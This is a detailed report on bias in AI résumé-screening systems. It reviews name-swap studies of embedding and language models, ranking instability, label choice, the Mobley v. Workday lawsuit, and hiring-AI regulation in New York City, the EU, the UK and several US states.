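The comparison favoured the rubric because the researchers based it on the guide that the officers had used to produce the original scores, and revised it when early models disagreed with the officers. Many employers have no such guide, and creating one takes considerable time and expertise. Only eight of the 396 measures came from CVs, while 335 came from transcripts. When the researchers used random subsets of the measures, bias stayed near zero but the quality of the admitted class fell. A rubric for CVs alone might therefore pass a counterfactual test but still be poor at finding the best applicants.

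A rubric also cannot stop biased labels from distorting how much weight a model gives to legitimate criteria. The researchers showed this by adding points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men than women held. The rubric models still passed the counterfactual test and admitted more women than the ordinary embeddings did. But they learned to overvalue those degrees, and as the added points increased, the original scores of the people they admitted eventually fell below those of the people chosen with ordinary embeddings.

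### Choosing what the model predicts

Employers can sometimes avoid part of the problem by training the model on a different label. Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained to predict a biased decision inherits the bias, while one trained to predict outcomes among the people selected can reverse it.

Suppose that applicants with identical CVs would perform at level 1, 2, 3 or 4, in equal numbers among Black and white applicants. A hiring manager can judge the level at interview, but the data do not record that judgement. The manager hires white applicants from level 2 upwards and Black applicants only from level 3. A model that can identify race would make these predictions for the same CV:

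| What the model predicts | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hires the person | 75% | 50% |
| Performance, counting rejected people as zero | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Performance among people hired | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The last model favours Black applicants because those who met the higher standard performed better. Its predictions are still wrong, since the true average is 2.5 for both groups. If debiasing hid race completely, the model would predict the same performance for everyone with this CV. Debiasing can therefore remove a correction that favours the group the manager held to a higher standard. The argument also assumes that the employer measures performance fairly.

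A model trained on outcomes can still reduce diversity, as Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) found in *Hiring as Exploration*. They trained a standard model on interviewed applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company, to predict which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them. The model used recorded details such as education and work history, not text embeddings.

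The model would have reduced the proportion of Black and Hispanic people among interviewees to 4.2%, from 9.4% under the company's recruiters. It would also have increased the proportion of women from 34% to 41%, so a favourable result for gender does not guarantee one for race. The researchers estimate that the company would have hired 32% of the model's choices, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices. The estimate is partly inferred, because many of the model's choices never had an interview.

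In the 2024 working paper of the same study, Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiring outcomes depend on managers' judgements and may also be biased. They still prefer using these outcomes to two common alternatives, predicting the recruiter's decision or counting as a failure everyone the recruiter rejected.

They also tested a model that gave extra points to applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the training data, so that the company could learn how such applicants did. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of its choices and women 38%, and the estimated hiring rate was 27%. This model would have been somewhat less accurate in the short term than the standard model, but much better than the company's recruiters on both diversity and hiring rate.

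Recruiters' inconsistency can accidentally provide some of the same information. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports a field experiment in which a company trained a model to predict which software engineers would pass its interviews, then let it overrule human screeners in randomly selected cases. The model's additional picks were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose. The company also hired more women, more people from racial minorities and more graduates of non-elite colleges. Cowgill attributes these results to screeners having occasionally interviewed the kinds of people they usually rejected, so the training data included evidence of how well such people could do. His theory predicts that a model will preserve or worsen the bias if screeners reject a group too consistently.

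Cowgill also found that the model's weights were a poor guide to its effects. A model can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if human screeners penalise it more. Similarly, Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's", which shows that it treated some women unfairly but does not show whether women would have done better or worse with the recruiters alone.

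## What do controlled tests show about discrimination by CV screening models?

Changing only the name on a CV can change how a screening model ranks or scores it, but the direction of the effect depends on the model and the test. In a 2024 test of three embedding models, CVs with white-sounding names usually ranked above otherwise identical CVs with Black-sounding names. Most later tests of language models that score or approve applicants have found a small preference for women. Many of these models also slightly favour Black applicants, although some give Black men lower scores. Embedding rankings are also unstable. In a 2025 study, replacing a name with another from the same group pushed CVs off the shortlist about as often as changing the applicant's apparent race or gender.

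### Embedding models as CV rankers

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested the three large open embedding models that performed best at document retrieval in April 2024. All three are based on Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, so they belong to an earlier generation than the models vendors can use today.

The researchers took 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put a name at the top of each CV. The surname was always Williams, which is about as likely to belong to a Black American as to a white one. They chose 20 first names each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They started with the most distinctively Black male names, then chose the other groups' names by how often each name appears in a large collection of text. The Black women's names were about as frequent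 as the Black men's, and the white names were about 5.5 times as frequent, to reflect the relative sizes of the white and Black populations in the United States.

Each model ranked the CVs by cosine similarity to each job description. The researchers kept the top 10% and tested statistically whether the groups were equally represented among them. Since the same CVs appeared under every group's names, an unbiased model would have selected the groups equally. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

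| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

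Black men did worst by a wide margin. The gender results are harder to interpret, because men's names did better overall, even though women's names were favoured more often within each race. An audit of gender alone would have missed that Black men did worse than Black women.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not measure the size of the gaps. Wilson and Caliskan report one case in which accountants with white names had an advantage of about 10% over those with Black names. A re-analysis by Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, found an average impact ratio of 0.76 between white and Black men for one model, taking the ratio for whichever group did worse in each ranking.

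The result for race also depended on how the researchers matched the names. With white names about as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent preference for white names may therefore have been a preference for common names. The first set of names better indicates what would happen to real applicants, because white Americans tend to have more common names, while the second better shows whether the models respond to race itself. A developer needs both tests, since a penalty for rare names could also affect immigrants and other groups that the researchers did not test.

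A name also tends to matter more when the rest of the CV is short. The models treated men and women significantly differently in 85% of tests when the CV contained only a name and a job title, compared with 63% for full CVs.

Wilson and Caliskan did not test a debiased embedding. Only the names differed between their CVs, so deleting the names would have removed every gap in the experiment. They consider deleting names a naive remedy for real CVs, because proxies would remain.

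### Unstable rankings

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, tested four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 525 CVs written by a language model and 1,175 from a public collection, with 100 first names for each of the same four groups. They took the shortlist of CVs that ranked highest for a vacancy, changed the names, and counted how many CVs dropped off it.

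Changing names to suggest a different race or gender made the models drop an average of 46% of the CVs in their top five. Even with a list of 100, every model dropped more than 12%. The models dropped CVs at similar rates when the new name came from the same group as the old one, so these figures alone do not show severe discrimination. Edits unrelated to names, such as adding ten typing errors, also changed the rankings, though usually less. Replacing line breaks with spaces made Mistral's model drop 73% of the CVs in its top five.

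A name-swap test therefore needs a control. If 46 of 100 shortlisted CVs drop out when a white name becomes a Black one, and 44 drop out when it becomes another white name, only two of the 46 losses can be attributed to the change of race. The other 44 occur because many CVs have nearly equal scores, so almost any edit can move one across the cutoff.

Similar drop-out rates do not rule out discrimination, so a tester also has to compare the two directions of change. Mistral's model dropped 63% of its top five when men's names became women's, but 28% when women's names became men's. Random instability would affect both changes about equally, so this difference suggests that the model favoured men. The other three models tended to favour women. For race, the same three dropped more CVs when white names became Black names than the reverse, which agrees with Wilson and Caliskan's main result.

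When the researchers changed awards, clubs and volunteering that signal identity, as well as the name, the drop-out rate rose by 16 percentage points for changes from white to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to white.

Unstable rankings harm individual applicants even when they favour no group, since a qualified person can lose a place because of a line break. Debiasing addresses a different problem, and there is no reason to expect that removing gender from an embedding will make its rankings less sensitive to formatting.

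The study also covered CV summaries, which recruiters may read instead of the originals. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant had three language models write summaries and compared features such as tone and reading ease. These features differed significantly by race in nearly 10% of comparisons and by gender in about 1%. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, again concluded that the bias was most notable at the retrieval stage.

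### Language models as CV scorers

A growing number of tests ask a language model to judge each CV directly. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100, with names, work histories and skills assigned at random. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

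Averaging the scores of men and women almost hides the penalty for Black men. Compared with white men, Black applicants scored an average of (0.38 − 0.30)/2 = 0.04 points higher and white applicants (0.22 + 0)/2 = 0.11 points higher, so the overall race gap is only about 0.07 points.

Gaps of a fraction of a point in average scores can still affect who passes, because the model usually gave scores in multiples of five. If 6% of Black men lost five points each, their average would fall by only 0.3, but those who dropped from 80 to 75 would miss a cutoff of 80. About 35% of all applicants reached that cutoff. Compared with similar white men, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to reach it, white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely.

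An and colleagues later published a version in *PNAS Nexus* that covered five models and estimated differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores, according to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to decide whether to offer applicants a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real American job advertisements and pairs of invented applicants who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the white and Black applicants differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 of these and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs in favour of white applicants. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white applicants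 and nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

Three other studies used different outputs or settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on applications for jobs in Japan. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and applicants who were not white. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) examined five models' salary estimates for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that signalled different combinations of gender and ethnicity.

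| Test | Output | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Score out of 100 | Women 0.45 points higher | Black men 0.30 points below white men; Black women 0.38 above them |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Interview, yes or no | Men favoured by 1.9 percentage points | White applicants favoured by 2.1 percentage points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Interview, yes or no | From no significant gap to 5.8 points in favour of women | From no significant gap to 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants |
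| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Score | Women higher with all five models, significantly with four | Not reported |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher | Less consistent between models |

In the Japanese study, the effect ranged from 0.07 (Llama 3.3 70B) to 0.38 (GPT-4o) standard deviations of the paired score differences. Karvonen and Marks also found preferences for women and Black applicants once they added realistic details about the employer.

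Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between models from 2023 and later ones. The evidence for a clean reversal is weak, because their panel has only one model from 2023, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The studies agree more on later models, most of which favour women when scoring or selecting applicants.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this comes from the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct a model's biases. This is plausible and would explain why models that favour Black applicants often favour women too. But successive models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot confirm the explanation. It also has little bearing on embedding models, whose final training usually teaches them to place matching texts close together. An employer therefore can't infer from these results which groups its embedding model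 favours.

### Why the results disagree

The contradictory results for GPT-3.5 show how much test design matters. One team asked the model to score a CV, while the other asked for a one-word answer based on a short structured profile. The teams also used different names and job information, and perhaps different releases of the model, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Which group appears to benefit can depend on the type of output tested. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. An employer that tested only the shortlist would miss the pay gap.

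When a model chooses between two applicants, their order can matter far more than their gender. *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed-gender pairs, but the applicant in its preferred position in 92.8%. A test that always listed the woman in the same position would mostly measure the effect of position.

The prompt also affects the results. In a separate experiment on 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues tested the effect of a man's name, title and pronouns while keeping the rest of the wording constant. These details raised the estimated salary for three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Using stereotypically masculine descriptions, such as "decisive", instead of feminine ones, such as "empathetic", raised the estimate in all eight cases, and removing names and pronouns would not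 remove this effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models' biases vary by job, so an employer can't safely assume that a result for one vacancy applies to another. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's preferences were similar across male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. But a Bloomberg investigation described by Wilson and Caliskan found that OpenAI's models disadvantaged different groups in different occupations, and disadvantaged no group among retail workers.

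Using a CV without a name as the baseline can also mislead testers. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to identical CVs without them. On two of the CVs, one Claude model scored the versions with Black, Hispanic and white names all higher than the nameless version. A tester who compared only the Black names with the nameless version would have wrongly concluded that the model favoured Black applicants.

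A test can also fail to detect bias because its cutoff is too lenient. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested models on CVs with identifying fields removed. Models could still infer applicants' ethnic or cultural background from the remaining text, but most of them shortlisted everyone, so there was no difference in selection to measure. On a 100-point scale, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. This is encouraging evidence that such leakage need not lead to unequal scores. However, the researchers warn that their measures may be too coarse to detect faint effects, which could still affect an employer that interviews only the top 2%.

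One large gap in scores is a poor guide to the typical difference between groups of names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that a model called Nemotron gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. This compares only one pair of groups, and ten groups make 45 possible pairs for every job.

### Age and disability

Most tests cover only race and gender, so there is much less evidence on age and disability. The best-known disability study, by Kate Glazko and colleagues in 2024, added disability-related items, such as awards, to an otherwise identical CV. An extra award should help an applicant, but Keita and colleagues note that these additions lowered GPT-4's ranking of the CV. Wilson and Caliskan report that CVs mentioning disability in this way came first in only 25% of cases. Instructions to be fair reduced the bias.

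In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested an embedding ranker of the kind that staffing firms use. They created 100 basic CVs for each of five jobs and nine altered versions of each CV, covering signs of age and disability as well as gender, language and place of residence. Average cosine similarity rose very slightly for all nine versions, by no more than 0.0074. Between 84% and 92% of the CVs in each top ten kept their places.

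These results met the researchers' thresholds for score changes and shortlist retention, but they are weak evidence that the ranker treats older or disabled applicants fairly. The researchers, who work for ManpowerGroup, present the data as an illustration of their method, not as an assessment of a system in use. Any random change to the ranking also lowers retention, so without a neutral edit for comparison, retention cannot distinguish discrimination from instability.

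### Comparison with human recruiters

In the best-known experiment on human recruiters, run by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in Boston and Chicago and published in 2004, white names received 50% more callbacks than Black names. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Keita and colleagues report that distinctively Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give a gap of 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and note that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was larger.

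Comparing percentage points can be misleading when the callback rates differ. In the 2004 experiment, the rates were about 6.5% and 9.7%, a gap of about 3.2 points, so the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) was 0.67. If 35% of white men reach GPT-3.5's cutoff of 80 and Black men are 1.4 points less likely to do so, the ratio is 33.6/35, or 0.96. By this measure the model's penalty was much smaller than the employers', although a stricter cutoff could increase it.

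Human recruiters also discriminate by age and disability. Keita and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments in which discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. The lack of good tests for these biases in screening models is therefore a serious gap.

These comparisons do not show whether replacing recruiters with a model would make hiring fairer. The field experiments measured how real employers responded to applications, while the model tests simulated a single step of hiring. A fair comparison would give recruiters and the model the same applications and the same number of available places.

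### What synthetic CVs can show

Testers can use synthetic CVs to isolate the effect of a single detail. If two CVs differ only in the name, and the tester has controlled for order and random variation, the name must have caused any consistent difference in the result. Real applications cannot isolate the effect as cleanly because applicants differ in many ways at once.

Keita and colleagues point out that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender. Even with a clause listing affiliations, the models in their study identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time, usually answering that race could not be determined, but they recognised the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions almost every time. Some comparisons between "white" and "Black" CVs may therefore be closer to comparing an applicant whose race the model cannot identify with one whose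 race it can.

The test CVs may be unrepresentative. Wilson and Caliskan, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, and Keita and colleagues all used the same public collection, which apparently came from a CV-building website, so the three studies are less independent than they seem. Almost all of these CVs have "Company Name" in place of employers' names, which removes information that a real recruiter or model would use. In the 2025 retrieval study, which also used CVs written by language models, changes in spacing removed an average of 28% of the generated CVs from the shortlists, compared with 15% of those from the public collection. The researchers suggest that the generated CVs were more uniform in format, so tests based on them may exaggerate how unstable the rankings of real applicants would be.

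Name-swap tests also miss any bias that does not depend on the swapped details, as with the redacted applications in the study by Isley and colleagues. Finding such bias requires real applications and a reliable judgement of who was qualified.

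## What do lawsuits, regulators and required audits show about tools in use?

Lawsuits, regulators and required audits have produced little evidence about how fairly screening tools treat real applicants, and almost none about debiased embeddings. The best-known lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, is in its fourth year, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits, but few have done so, and the required calculation can miss the bias that debiasing tends to leave behind. The European Union and several American states also regulate hiring software, but they mostly let suppliers and employers choose the test.

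### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his complaint. He alleges that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He also alleges that he submitted one application at 12:55 am and received a rejection less than an hour later.

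Mobley's CV lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Deleting his name would therefore not hide his race or sex, and a reader could estimate his age from the graduation date.

Three more named plaintiffs have joined him. Together they allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this.

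The case now concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a CV and a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Other vendors use embeddings for this task. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two companies built the three tools using different training data, and that each customer decides which ones to switch on.

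Workday denies all the claims. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," it said in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if job qualifications are the only intended inputs, the tools could still discriminate, because a college or a career break can be both a qualification and a proxy for a protected trait.

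### Why a software vendor can be liable

American employment discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was none of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if its customers had given its software a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview, and she found it plausible that they had. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that it finds workers for employers.

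Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor can't be liable as an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work, since doing so would let employers avoid the law by automating their decisions.

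Under this theory, a vendor is not liable as an agent if its software only carries out criteria that the employer chose, as a spreadsheet does when an employer sorts applicants by age. No court has yet settled whether this exception covers vendors that supply embedding scores. They would probably find it hard to rely on, because the embedding model, not the employer, determines which CVs count as similar to the job description.

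Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. This makes the case more relevant to debiased embeddings, whose developers are usually trying to prevent discrimination.

### The collective age claim

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". People qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the software either passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

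The immediate effect of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) was only to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. More than 15,000 people have since joined. The order was not a finding of discrimination. Judge Lin applied a standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard" and did not weigh the two sides' evidence about whether the tools harm older applicants.

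To establish a case of disparate impact, the plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. They don't have to show that each applicant was qualified. Lin reasoned that applicants are injured when they have to compete on unequal terms, even if they would not have got the job, though their qualifications could affect whether they can claim damages.

The first step is therefore closer to comparing selection rates than to measuring the gap in how often a tool rejects qualified men and qualified women. A tool that passed equal shares of men and women but rejected a larger share of the qualified women than of the qualified men might never reach the second step.

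### The case in 2026

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Lin rules that disparate impact claims under the federal age law are open to job applicants, but dismisses some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim | The age claim continues, and the plaintiffs may correct the dismissed claims |
| 29 May | Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refuses to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data | The plaintiffs must find other evidence |
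| 22 June | Lin allows the corrected California and disability claims, but dismisses a new claim of bias against Asian Americans | Workday must answer for its own conduct under California law |
| 6 July | Lin refuses to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim | The case continues in her court |
| 14 September | The plaintiffs ask to represent nationwide classes of applicants | Undecided |
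| 10 November | Workday opposes the request and asks Lin to dissolve the age collective | Hearing on 9 March 2027 |

Lin's March ruling conflicts with rulings by federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age law. Workday pointed to Congress's failed attempts to extend the law to applicants, but HR Dive reports that Lin noted the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she later refused to allow an immediate appeal because it would not bring the case materially closer to an end.

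These rulings decided what the plaintiffs may try to prove. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a defendant who moves to dismiss argues that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. In her summary, the March ruling did little beyond letting the case continue.

The June ruling bears most directly on residual bias. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring algorithms can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that Lin let this claim proceed because it fell within the changes to the complaint she had already permitted. She did not find that Workday's software works this way. If a tool did, removing gender or race from its embeddings would not stop it from inferring poor health.

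Lin also ruled that California law can make Workday liable for what it does at its California headquarters, even if its customers aren't liable or the applicant lives elsewhere. A vendor based in California therefore can't assume that only the employers who use its tools are responsible for them.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two court filings from November that set out Workday's main defence. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and at nearly 500 that had not.

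The high rate of rejection weakens this last argument. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applications fail whether or not the employer uses AI, so rejections by both kinds of employer don't show whether the tools made rejection more likely for older people. For the same reason, Mobley's rejections alone cannot show that the software discriminated. Either side would need to compare outcomes for similar older and younger applicants at employers with and without the tools.

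### Other cases

There have been few other lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley in court. But Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had not sued any employer over the use of AI, even before the federal government changed its policy on disparate impact in 2025.

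iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A fixed age limit discriminates directly, so this often-cited case provides no evidence about bias that a model learns from text.

Two later lawsuits concern tools closer to those in this field. In Harper v. Sirius XM Radio, filed in 2025, a Black applicant alleges that the broadcaster's screening software used proxies for race. In January 2026 two applicants sued the vendor Eightfold AI, alleging that it compiled reports on job seekers without the disclosures required by consumer reporting law. The Eightfold case concerns disclosure rather than discrimination, but if it succeeds, applicants could gain a way to see how a vendor scored them.

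### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring public evidence about deployed tools. Employers that use an automated employment decision tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

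Under the city's rules, if a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and calculates the impact ratio from the share of each group that scores above it. Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

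Including combinations of race and sex is a strength, because separate figures for each could miss a penalty for Black men like the one Wilson and Caliskan found.

The New York audit's use of the median is a serious weakness for tools built on debiased embeddings, because linear debiasing can leave one group's scores more spread out than the other's. In the earlier example, half of group A and half of group B score above the median, so the audit would report a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, although the ratio at the employer's cutoff was 0.38.

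The rules also don't require separate figures for each occupation. In the earlier engineering example, if the pool has equal numbers of men and women, 50.6% of the men and 49.4% of the women score above the overall median after debiasing. The audit would report a ratio of 0.98, although the ratio among engineers was 0.57.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that investigators who checked 391 employers found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do either. An outsider usually can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

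New York City has had the same difficulty in enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's own enforcement department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

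The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still miss the same things unless the city also changed the calculation.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act regulates suppliers before their tools reach the market. Suppliers of high-risk hiring systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also check their training and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Employers must monitor the system and tell candidates that it makes or helps make decisions about them.

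Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems, so there is not yet a body of compliance evidence.

The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio, a leakage test or any other single measure, and suppliers of hiring systems assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. A supplier could therefore examine its data carefully, debias its embeddings and report that a linear probe performs at chance level, without measuring what happens to qualified applicants at an employer's cutoff. Regulators can demand the documentation, so they are more likely than the public to notice that omission.

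The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several suppliers of tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates, and published its findings in November 2024. It made nearly 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names or applications, often without the candidates' knowledge.

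The regulator considered these guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively. This is also a problem for anyone testing a debiased embedding, who needs to know each applicant's group. Labels inferred from names will put people whose names are unusual for their group in the wrong category, which can hide a real gap between groups.

The audits reviewed how suppliers handled personal data, and the regulator did not publish selection rates for each tool. In June 2025 it announced it would also examine how employers use automated decisions in recruitment.

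### American federal and state law

Federal law still allows disparate impact claims, but the government has largely stopped supporting them. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on assessing the impact of hiring algorithms, which the agency had cited in Mobley's case, was later deleted.

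Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Once applicants show that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, applicants can win if the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that was less discriminatory. A debiased embedding could help an employer if it made outcomes fairer, but calling it debiased is no defence against a disparity in the results.

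State rules vary more:

- **California** applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated decision systems from October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results.
- **Illinois** has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring.
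- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law based mainly on notices, explanations and human review, which takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois's ban on using ZIP codes shows how difficult it is to regulate proxies by naming them. An employer can delete a ZIP code from a CV, but Parasurama and Sedoc found that many ordinary words can act as proxies too. The state's broader ban on discriminatory effects is more useful against an embedding because it doesn't depend on identifying the proxy.

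| Regime | What it examines | Would it detect residual bias in a debiased embedding? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Selection rates, or shares scoring above the median, by sex and race | Often, if the gap is large and general; it can miss gaps at a strict cutoff or within an occupation |
| EU AI Act | The supplier's data, documentation and monitoring | Only if the supplier or a regulator chooses suitable tests |
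| UK data protection audits | How suppliers collect, infer and use personal data | They could reveal that a supplier had not tested properly, but are unlikely to measure the bias |
| US federal law | Disparities in outcomes, after someone complains or sues | Yes, if the bias affects selection and the applicants can obtain the data |
| California | Outcomes, records and the quality of any bias testing | As under federal law, with better records |
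| Illinois | Discriminatory effects and the use of ZIP codes | Only after a complaint, since the law requires no test |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Notices, explanations and human review | Unlikely, because one person's explanation doesn't reveal a gap between groups |

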